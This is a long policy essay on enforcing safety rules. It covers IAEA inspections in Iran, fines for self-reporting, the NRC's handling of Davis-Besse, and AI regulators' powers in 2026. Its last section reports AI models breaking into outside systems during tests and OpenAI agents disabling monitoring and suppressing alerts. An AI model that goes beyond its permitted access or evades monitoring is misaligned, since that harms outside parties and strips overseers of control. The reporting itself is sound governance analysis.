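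The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year, and later stopped applying the Additional Protocol and removed the extra monitoring equipment. According to a description of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency therefore lost what it calls continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran was making. The agency would need an unbroken record to be sure that none had gone to a secret plant.

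Inspectors could still measure Iran's enriched uranium, but monitoring did not stop the stock from growing. In November 2024, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that the plants at Natanz and Fordow were under regular inspection (IAEA (2024)). Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from 274.8 to 408.6 kg in about three months in early 2025, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The agency considers about 42 kg of this material, which contains about 25 kg of uranium-235 (one significant quantity), enough for one bomb if it is enriched further. Iran had therefore added enough for roughly three bombs.

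### The strikes and the end of inspection

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing that day, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States later joined the attacks, which lasted until 24 June. The IAEA (2025) reported that it stopped its field work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had to assess the damage from commercial satellite images.

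Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs. According to Euronews (2025), that figure combines inspectors' checks up to 12 June with information from Iran and estimates based on how the plants had been operating. Inspectors have not verified the stock since.

Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June under a new law. Negotiators agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections of the bombed sites could resume, but Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement after the agency's board passed a critical resolution in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed. By February 2026, the agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form or where, PBS reported.

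American and Iranian officials held another round of nuclear talks on 26 February. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a war that was still going on in November. AFP, in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), reported that some nuclear sites had been hit in the new war, while Reuters reported no major strikes on them since June 2025.

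An outline agreement to end the war raised hopes in June 2026. Grossi said that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to News Channel 5's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). No final deal followed, and on 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

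In November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, so by early December about 17 checks on Iran's stock had been missed.

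Even if Iran readmits the inspectors, they may not be able to establish what happened to the uranium. If they find 400 of the 441 kg, the other 41 kg, almost enough for a bomb, might be buried under rubble, or somebody might have taken it. To rule out the second possibility, the accounts would have to be accurate to within about 9 percent, at sites where explosions may have scattered or destroyed some of the material. Furlong reports in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* that former officials who worked on earlier Iran talks expect a "heavy slog".

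### Is Iran stonewalling, or is monitoring impossible under attack?

Iran told the UN nuclear agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was publicly threatening to attack Iranian nuclear facilities, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It said it would resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. Iran also fears that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. The United States sits on the agency's board and has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran says nobody can guarantee that the United States would not use inspectors' findings for further attacks. Iranian officials deny any breach and blame the lack of access on the bombing.

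The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They argue that a country cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. They also cite the IAEA's view that no technical or safety problem now prevents inspectors from entering the bombed sites. In September, they said the IAEA's board had already delayed its report to the Security Council for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).

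Iran's fear is reasonable. Two states, one of them a member of the agency's board, bombed sites that inspectors had been visiting, and threats of more attacks continue. But this fear does not fully explain Iran's failure to cooperate. Iran removed monitoring equipment years before the strikes, and it had long failed to explain uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites. It could also report in writing where its uranium is, although it might fear that this too would reveal a target. The agency has suggested gradual, technical steps towards the inspectors' return, which would test both sides' claims at less risk than opening every site at once.

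### Does the wider record show that safeguards work?

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are the worst cases, so they give a poor idea of how safeguards usually perform. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, according to NEI Magazine. It found no sign that declared nuclear material had left peaceful use in any of the 175 countries for which it could draw a conclusion. For 75 of them, it also concluded that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use.

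It is hard to say how much of this is due to inspectors. Many countries never wanted a bomb, could not afford one, or relied on a nuclear-armed ally. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards weapons in the 1970s and stopped largely because of American pressure. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining the treaty. This may mean that membership restrains countries, or only that countries determined to have a bomb stay out.

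Some evidence suggests that safeguards made cheating harder. Iraq's quickest route to a bomb was to use its inspected fuel, but for years it left that fuel alone and spent a fortune on secret enrichment. It turned to the fuel only when it expected a war. Inspection had made using the fuel risky enough to avoid until then, but it could not prevent the secret enrichment.

### Sanctions, negotiation and force

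Once inspectors have found a breach, other governments have to do something about it. This has taken much longer than detection.

| Case | First evidence to finding of breach | Finding to Security Council report | Report to first UN nuclear sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, from 1992 | 9 months | None | 13 years |
| Iran, from 2002 | 3 years | 4 months | 11 months |
| Iran, from 2019 (undeclared uranium traces) | 6 years | 15 months | New sanctions unlikely |

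Sanctions depend on the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block them. The Council imposed nuclear sanctions on North Korea only after its first nuclear test, and North Korea conducted five more tests by 2017. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), new sanctions on Iran are unlikely because Russia and China, which opposed the September referral, can veto them.

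The 2015 deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned. But Russia and China dispute their validity, and Iran has not readmitted the inspectors.

Negotiation kept inspectors in place for longer. The Yongbyon reactor could produce roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year, so an eight-year freeze prevented about 48 kg, or six significant quantities. North Korea also abandoned two larger reactors. The Iran deal held for about three years before the United States left it. Critics say both agreements rewarded governments for earlier violations and left them with the skills and equipment to start again. North Korea also appears to have pursued enrichment during the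 freeze. Both agreements gained time, but either side could end them within months. A deal that removes the dangerous material would be harder to reverse, but Iran's security chief has refused to send the country's enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

Force can act faster than either, but its record is mixed. In 2007, Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the agency later concluded was very likely a secret reactor, and there is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor removed one possible source of plutonium, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it also led Iraq to start a larger and more determined programme in secret.

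An attacker can only destroy what it knows about. According to a survey that the US Air Force commissioned after the 1991 war, planners began with two nuclear targets in Iraq, and inspectors later found more than twenty sites. The inspectors, who had the right to go anywhere, did more than the bombing to end the programme. An attacker may also act on a false alarm. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States invaded that month anyway, and its own searches found no such programme.

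The threat of force can deter a government only if it expects to be safer when it complies. A chance of timely detection above 20 percent deters a government that values a secret bomb at 10 (G) and would lose 40 (L) if caught, if it expects no attacks when it complies. But if it expects to lose c from attacks even when it complies, the chance has to be above (G + c)/(G + L).

| Expected loss from attacks despite complying | Chance of timely detection needed |
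|---|---|
| 0 | More than 20% |
| 10 | More than 40% |
| 20 | More than 60% |
| 40 | No chance is high enough |

If an attack also drives out the inspectors, the chance of detection falls just when deterrence requires it to rise. The attackers can reply that the board had found Iran in breach. Even so, Iran would need some assurance that readmitting inspectors would make another attack less likely.

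The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped as a result. If so, the strikes ended the rapid growth of Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which inspectors had been able to measure but not prevent. The strikes also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium Iran already had. If most of it is buried and unusable, the strikes may have delayed a bomb by years. If Iran has kept it along with some centrifuges in a place nobody is watching, the delay could be much shorter, and outsiders would have less warning than before the bombing.

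## What should be punished if the final breach cannot be?

Iran had no bomb when the IAEA's board found it in breach in June 2025, so this was a precursor breach. The board could only refer the matter to other governments. A national regulator has more power over a company, since it can fine the company, stop its work or ask prosecutors to charge its managers. It has to use these powers on precursor breaches, because after the final breach there may be nobody left to punish.

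Precursor breaches include leaving out a required safeguard, reporting an accident late, lying to the regulator and keeping inspectors out. Companies can usually pay the fines for these breaches, and the breaches may be common enough for regulators to learn whether fines deter them. Suppose a regulator records 400 missing safeguards a year, doubles the fine, and records 300 the next year. A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the higher fine seems to work.

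But the fall could also mean that operators have started hiding a hundred breaches a year. The regulator would then know less about the danger and would think safety had improved.

### How large a discount does an honest report need?

Suppose a laboratory discovers that one of its air filters has failed, in breach of its licence. The fine is $10 million, and inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding out. If the laboratory says nothing, it expects to pay $1 million. If it reports the failure and has to pay the full fine, it loses $10 million, so it keeps quiet. Raising the fine to $50 million widens the gap, because the laboratory would then expect to pay $5 million if it said nothing and $50 million if it reported the failure.

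Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how to avoid this. If s is the fine for a breach that inspectors discover and p is the chance that they discover it, the fine for a reported breach should be p × s. The discount for reporting is therefore s(1 − p).

| Chance of discovery | Fine if inspectors find the breach | Highest fine at which the laboratory reports it | Discount |
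|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $1 million | 90% |
| 25% | $10 million | $2.5 million | 75% |
| 50% | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 90% | $10 million | $9 million | 10% |

The discount does not weaken deterrence, because the laboratory expects to lose $1 million for a failed filter whether or not it reports the failure. The regulator saves the cost of inspecting laboratories that have already confessed, and it hears about every breach that operators know of instead of one in ten. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small to achieve this.

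The right penalty discount for self-reporting depends on what the regulator already knows. It should be large for a company that reports before anyone suspects a violation, and very small for one that confesses when inspectors are about to find it. Offering the same discount in both cases would encourage companies to wait.

Reporting a breach can also bring costs besides the fine. Suppose the regulator will close the laboratory until the filter is replaced, and the closure will cost $3 million in lost work. The laboratory will then stay silent even if the regulator waives the fine for reported breaches, because a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine for hiding the breach has an expected cost of only $1 million. To get a report, the regulator has to raise that fine above $30 million or the chance of discovery above 30 percent. This is a serious problem where the harm could be irreversible,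 because the most important reports are those that require work to stop.

No discount helps if the operator doesn't know it has broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a company that doesn't know a chemical it uses is on a list of toxic substances.

### Near misses in American aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned pilots at other airlines.

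The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, has collected the reports since 1976. It removes the names before sharing what it has learned. If the FAA discovers the violation some other way, it will not fine or suspend a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The scheme has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

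The FAA waives the whole fine for pilots who report their own mistakes, a larger discount than Kaplow and Shavell's formula would give. This weakens deterrence little because the waiver covers only honest mistakes, which a fine would do little to prevent. The reports can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, since pilots choose what to send. Confidentiality would also be harder to preserve in an industry of five companies, where readers could often guess who had sent a report.

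### A lie must cost more than the breach it hides

Regulators have to deter deception as well as deal with honest mistakes. Suppose inspectors ask the laboratory for its filter records. If it hands over the real ones, it will certainly pay $10 million. If it forges them, the inspectors have a 20 percent chance of noticing, so if a forger who gets caught also pays $10 million, forging costs only $2 million on average. Honesty is cheaper only if the total penalty for the failed filter and the forgery exceeds $50 million.

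Economists call this marginal deterrence. Like Stigler's thief, a company that has already broken the rules needs a reason not to do something worse, so penalties must rise with the severity of the act. A company can't hide its refusal to let inspectors in, so the penalty for refusing only has to exceed the worst penalty the inspection could have led to.

Kaplow and Shavell show how to combine graded penalties with very harsh ones, although the arguments for the two seem to conflict. In their model, when breaches differ in gravity, the fine for a reported breach rises with the harm, up to a ceiling, and anyone caught hiding a breach gets the maximum penalty.

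A regulator cannot count on punishing the final breach, so the heaviest penalty has to apply to the last step before it. But an operator who has taken that step has nothing more to lose by going on. The regulator can give operators a reason to stop by promising a lower penalty to those who halt and report.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades violations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American reactor regulator, sorts violations into four severity levels, with Level I the most serious. Level IV violations are more than minor, but the NRC does not consider their risk significant. For most findings at operating reactors, it uses a separate colour scale from green to red. Under the agency's enforcement policy (NRC, 2019), officials consider what a violation could have caused as well as what it did cause.

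The base fine depends on the violation's severity level. A company gets one credit for finding the violation itself and another for correcting it promptly and thoroughly. It normally pays nothing if it gets both credits and double the base fine if it gets neither. The legal maximum is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026).

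The NRC took 71 enforcement actions for more serious violations in 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's blog post *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). In 56, it issued a formal notice without a fine. It proposed fines in 12, none of them against a reactor owner. The proposed fines totaled $203,400, an average of about $17,000 per action.

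The NRC regards the large share of notices without fines as a success, which it takes as a sign that most companies find and correct their own violations. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if the agency were reluctant to fine anyone. A $17,000 fine is trivial for the owner of a power plant, who has more to fear from extra inspections and an order to shut down.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

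Davis-Besse is a nuclear power plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. The water that cools its reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode steel if it leaks. The reactor's steel lid is six inches thick, and 69 nozzles pass through it. In spring 2001, another plant found large cracks around several nozzles of this kind. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would pour out through the hole.

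That August, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting longer. The inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes how the NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise under which the reactor ran until mid-February.

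In early March, workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found a hole the size of a pineapple. Acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had probably been corroding the steel for several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. It was not designed to do so and had started to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup safety systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

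FirstEnergy had won the delay with false information. It sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough. In a later agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Prosecutors alleged that the letters described inspections of parts of the lid that nobody could have inspected. FirstEnergy's records also falsely stated that staff had cleaned and checked the whole lid before restarting the reactor in May 2000.

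NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005), the letter proposing the fines, divided them up as follows:

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Operating with a leak for about 21 months | $5,000,000 |
| Restarting without finding the cause of the acid deposits | $110,000 |
| Failing to clean and inspect the lid fully | $110,000 |
| False maintenance records | $110,000 |
| False answers to the NRC about the nozzles | $120,000 |

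The $5.45 million total was the largest fine in the NRC's history, and FirstEnergy paid it in full. The NRC could have fined the company about $75 million just for operating with the leak. It said it aimed to deter, not to punish, and that the long shutdown had already cost FirstEnergy a lot. The plant was closed for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost about $600 million.

By Stigler's reasoning, the fines for the false information should have been larger than the fine for the leak. The two violations involving false information cost the company $230,000, less than a twentieth of the fine for the leak, although the NRC wrote that it would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known the truth. The law capped the fine for each of these two violations at the maximum for a single day.

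Criminal law made up some of the difference. In January 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million in fines and community projects in return for deferred prosecution. The Department of Justice linked the penalty to the revenue the company gained by delaying the inspection. A penalty set that way is too small to deter a company with a fair chance of escaping detection.

Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor. Juries convicted two, who received probation, and acquitted the third. The NRC banned one engineer from the nuclear industry for five years, as Fox News' *Record Fine Mulled for Ohio Nuke Plant* reported.

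A larger fine for the hole probably would not have prevented it. FirstEnergy stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if the lid failed, and its staff left the acid on it anyway, probably because they did not think it was dangerous. A prompt penalty for the incomplete cleaning in 2000 would not have depended on what they believed about the risk. The actual penalties came at least three years after the hole was discovered.

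### When to skip the lower rungs

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the standard account of how a regulator should escalate enforcement. The regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning, then imposes a fine, then seeks criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. Most cases end in the early stages, which costs little and keeps companies willing to share information. Persuasion works because the company knows it could eventually lose its licence.

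A regulator that escalates step by step uses a stronger measure only after a weaker one has failed, so it must be able to tolerate that failure. Suppose an operator has switched off a containment alarm, and there is a 30 percent chance that it will ignore a warning. If it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster before the next inspection. The expected cost of trying a warning first is then 0.3 × 0.001 × H, where H is the harm from the disaster in dollars. If H is $10 million, the expected cost is $3,000, and the regulator should send the warning. If H is $1 trillion, the expected cost is $300 million, and the regulator should halt the work immediately if a halt costs less than that.

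When the next breach could be irreversible, the regulator should suspend the work immediately rather than start with persuasion, warnings or fines. Fines, prosecution and permanent loss of the licence can come later, because the suspension has already removed the immediate danger and a slower process is less likely to ruin an innocent operator.

Some regulators can already impose strong measures immediately. The British data protection regulator normally escalates step by step, but its policy, quoted in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), lets it use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases where the public needs protection. British safety inspectors can prohibit any work that they believe risks serious injury, even if it breaks no rule. The prohibition can take effect at once, and an appeal does not automatically lift it. The US Nuclear Regulatory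 Commission can order an immediate shutdown when a violation leaves the public without adequate protection or casts doubt on the company's ability to provide it.

Officials may not use the power they have. By 2004, the NRC had ordered an operating reactor to shut down only once in 28 years, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had in effect demanded "absolute proof" of a safety problem at Davis-Besse, and had allowed the delay largely to save FirstEnergy money.

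The NRC's commissioners rejected both conclusions. Meserve (2003), then the agency's chairman, replied for them in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the staff had unanimously judged the delay safe, and that the nozzle cracks turned out to be about as large as the staff had predicted. He called it unfair to blame the staff for corrosion they did not know about. He was right about the cracks. But the staff had relied on false information from the company that wanted the delay, and GAO found that even the staff's flawed risk estimate was above the level the agency generally accepted.

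An official can justify a shutdown with far less than absolute proof. If shutting a reactor seven weeks early costs $50 million and a meltdown would do $100 billion of harm, the shutdown is worthwhile when it removes a meltdown risk of more than 1 in 2,000. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC replied that it already had enough. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand would at least make it harder for a company to argue for another delay.

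A stop order does nothing, however, about the pathogens already in a laboratory's freezer or a vial that someone has stolen.

### Executives and whistleblowers

Shareholders bear a company's fine, while a manager who postponed an inspection may already have collected a bonus and left. Regulators can also hold individuals responsible. British financial rules make named senior managers personally responsible for parts of their firm's conduct. At Davis-Besse, prosecutors charged engineers and a contractor but not FirstEnergy's top executives, so executives at other companies had little reason to fear being charged themselves.

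Personal penalties can also make concealment worse. If the company gets a lighter penalty for reporting but the engineer responsible goes to prison, the engineer will try to hide the breach from the company. Leniency therefore has to cover the people who know about the problem. Angelucci and Han observe that leniency schemes for companies often protect their employees as well, but that schemes for employees who come forward on their own are rare.

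Employees can make up for a shortage of inspectors. Suppose ten people at the laboratory know about a hidden breach, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Combined with an inspector's 10 percent chance of finding the breach, this raises the chance of discovery to 46 percent. The laboratory would then report its own breach even if doing so cost $4.6 million, compared with $1 million before, so it would report the broken filter and accept a $3 million closure.

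People will speak up only if they expect to keep their jobs. American nuclear workers who suffer retaliation have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay. The NRC can also fine the employer, and in July 2026 it clarified when it would consider doing so (NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026)). These remedies come after the employee has lost the job, and in a small industry other employers may remember who complained.

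### Penalties without harm, and rules without danger

Severe penalties are hard to defend when nothing has gone wrong. Reed and colleagues note that even a good safety system can only reduce risk, so regulators struggle to justify harsh penalties for isolated failures. The NRC's decision to impose a $5 million penalty when it could have imposed $75 million fits this pattern. A regulator can argue that the fine reflects the expected harm, as with the substandard chemical tank. But the company will dispute how likely the harm was, as it would in a lawsuit over punitive damages for a near miss. A stop order is easier to defend because the regulator only has to show that the work is too risky to continue, not that anyone deserves punishment.

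Rules about precursors can also turn into paperwork. Reed and colleagues warn that detailed requirements for how a company governs its AI systems tend to become a box-ticking exercise. Davis-Besse had plenty of paperwork, but staff closed at least three reports about acid on the lid without finding its source. The NRC's resident inspector had seen signs of the problem in 2000 without recognising what they meant. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer while the lid corroded, and therefore inspected the plant less.

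A company may also decide that it is safer to monitor very little, because careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against it, and without that evidence it can plausibly claim that it didn't know. Reduced penalties for self-reporting do not solve this, because a company that hasn't looked for violations has none to report. The regulator has to penalise the failure to monitor as heavily as the breach that a proper check would probably have found, and send its own inspectors to examine the equipment as well as the records.

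A regulator can also test its rules against records of near misses. If sites missing many safeguards have no more near misses than other sites, the rule about those safeguards is probably measuring the wrong thing. This test requires honest reporting, and it cannot show how often a near miss would have become a catastrophe.

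## What enforcement powers do AI regulators have in late 2026?

The AI industry had near misses of its own in the summer of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face reported a security incident, and the following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. By the end of the month, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI added a few details and promised a fuller account within weeks.

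Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic followed with reports of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Reports of these break-ins mention no deaths or injuries. To do more than read the companies' statements, a regulator needed the legal power to demand information and the power to make the companies change or stop, and few regulators had either.

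### What can the European Commission do?

The European Union has the broadest powers in force. Its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure.

The Commission works through its AI Office, which can now demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Office suspects a Europe-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, or it can restrict the model's sale in the EU. A developer that breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 15 million euros if its turnover is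 below 500 million euros.

Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the first requests had gone to developers of the world's most advanced models. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question is whether developers run their models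 in environments that the models can't break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had reached any organisation based in the EU.

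Virkkunen described the requests on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By 4 December, 136 days after the disclosure, the Commission had still not opened a formal case. That pace may be good enough for a break-in that is already over, but it would be far too slow for a danger that develops within days, the kind nuclear inspectors plan for.

### Does the AI Act cover tests inside a company?

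The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue the Commission has no power over them. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Act's wording supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these tests reached the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. The Commission's case would be stronger if an escaped model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in Europe, because the duty to assess risks continues for as long as a model is on the market.

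OpenAI could also argue in its defence that its break-in happened before 2 August. The Commission could answer that weak containment is a continuing failure, if it can show the weakness lasted beyond that date.

If the lawyers in this dispute are right, the Commission's powers begin only when a model is released, and a model that its developer uses internally could do irreversible harm before then.

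### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. California can therefore ask about unreleased models, a power that is in dispute in Europe.

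Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework. The law does not let officials stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

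The duty to report critical safety incidents is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in probably did not qualify on that ground. Deception counts even without injury if a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress alerts. That comes closer to the definition, but it would still qualify only if it materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

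New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a version with fines of up to $10 million and $30 million and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that lowered the fines and removed the ban. Illinois has also passed a transparency law.

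### The federal government's voluntary accord

Vice President JD Vance said the Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House announced an accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

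On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

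Keeping their promises might still help the companies avoid stricter laws, and a company that missed a public deadline would embarrass itself in front of the president. These incentives are weakest when an auditor recommends holding back a very profitable model, which is also when they matter most, because the auditor can't legally enforce the recommendation. Each company also chooses its own auditor.

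A separate voluntary scheme lets the government examine models before release. In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for these reviews by 1 August, and they finished on time. Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework, so companies that had not attended the briefing on it had to decide whether to join without reading it.

The government has also acted without a developer's consent. In June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after launch, citing national security. According to Gillian Hadfield's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Anthropic denied that the behaviour in question was dangerous, said that rival models could do the same, and complained that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins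 University, took no side but observed that there was no neutral way to settle the argument. An order like this can take effect quickly, which is valuable when the harm could be irreversible. But without published criteria or independent evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order is justified, a false alarm or politically motivated.

### What would the FRONTIER Act add?

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require developers of the most powerful models to let licensed private organisations test them. Hadfield, who helped develop the idea and wrote in support of the bill, compares this to a crash test. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the organisations would report to it at least twice a year. If one of them found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney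 general could ask a court to block it.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. This version keeps the verifiers for the largest developers, of which there are about five. It would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that a catastrophe was imminent. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

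Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in within 72 hours, because losing control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The bill's emergency power would probably not have applied, because the bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage.

The verifiers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act on it. Smaller frontier developers would have no verifier, so for them the Secretary would depend on incident reports. The bill gives officials no power to demand further documents after a report arrives, provides no money for the new office and does not protect whistleblowers. It would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If a court struck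 down the federal duties but left the override standing, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

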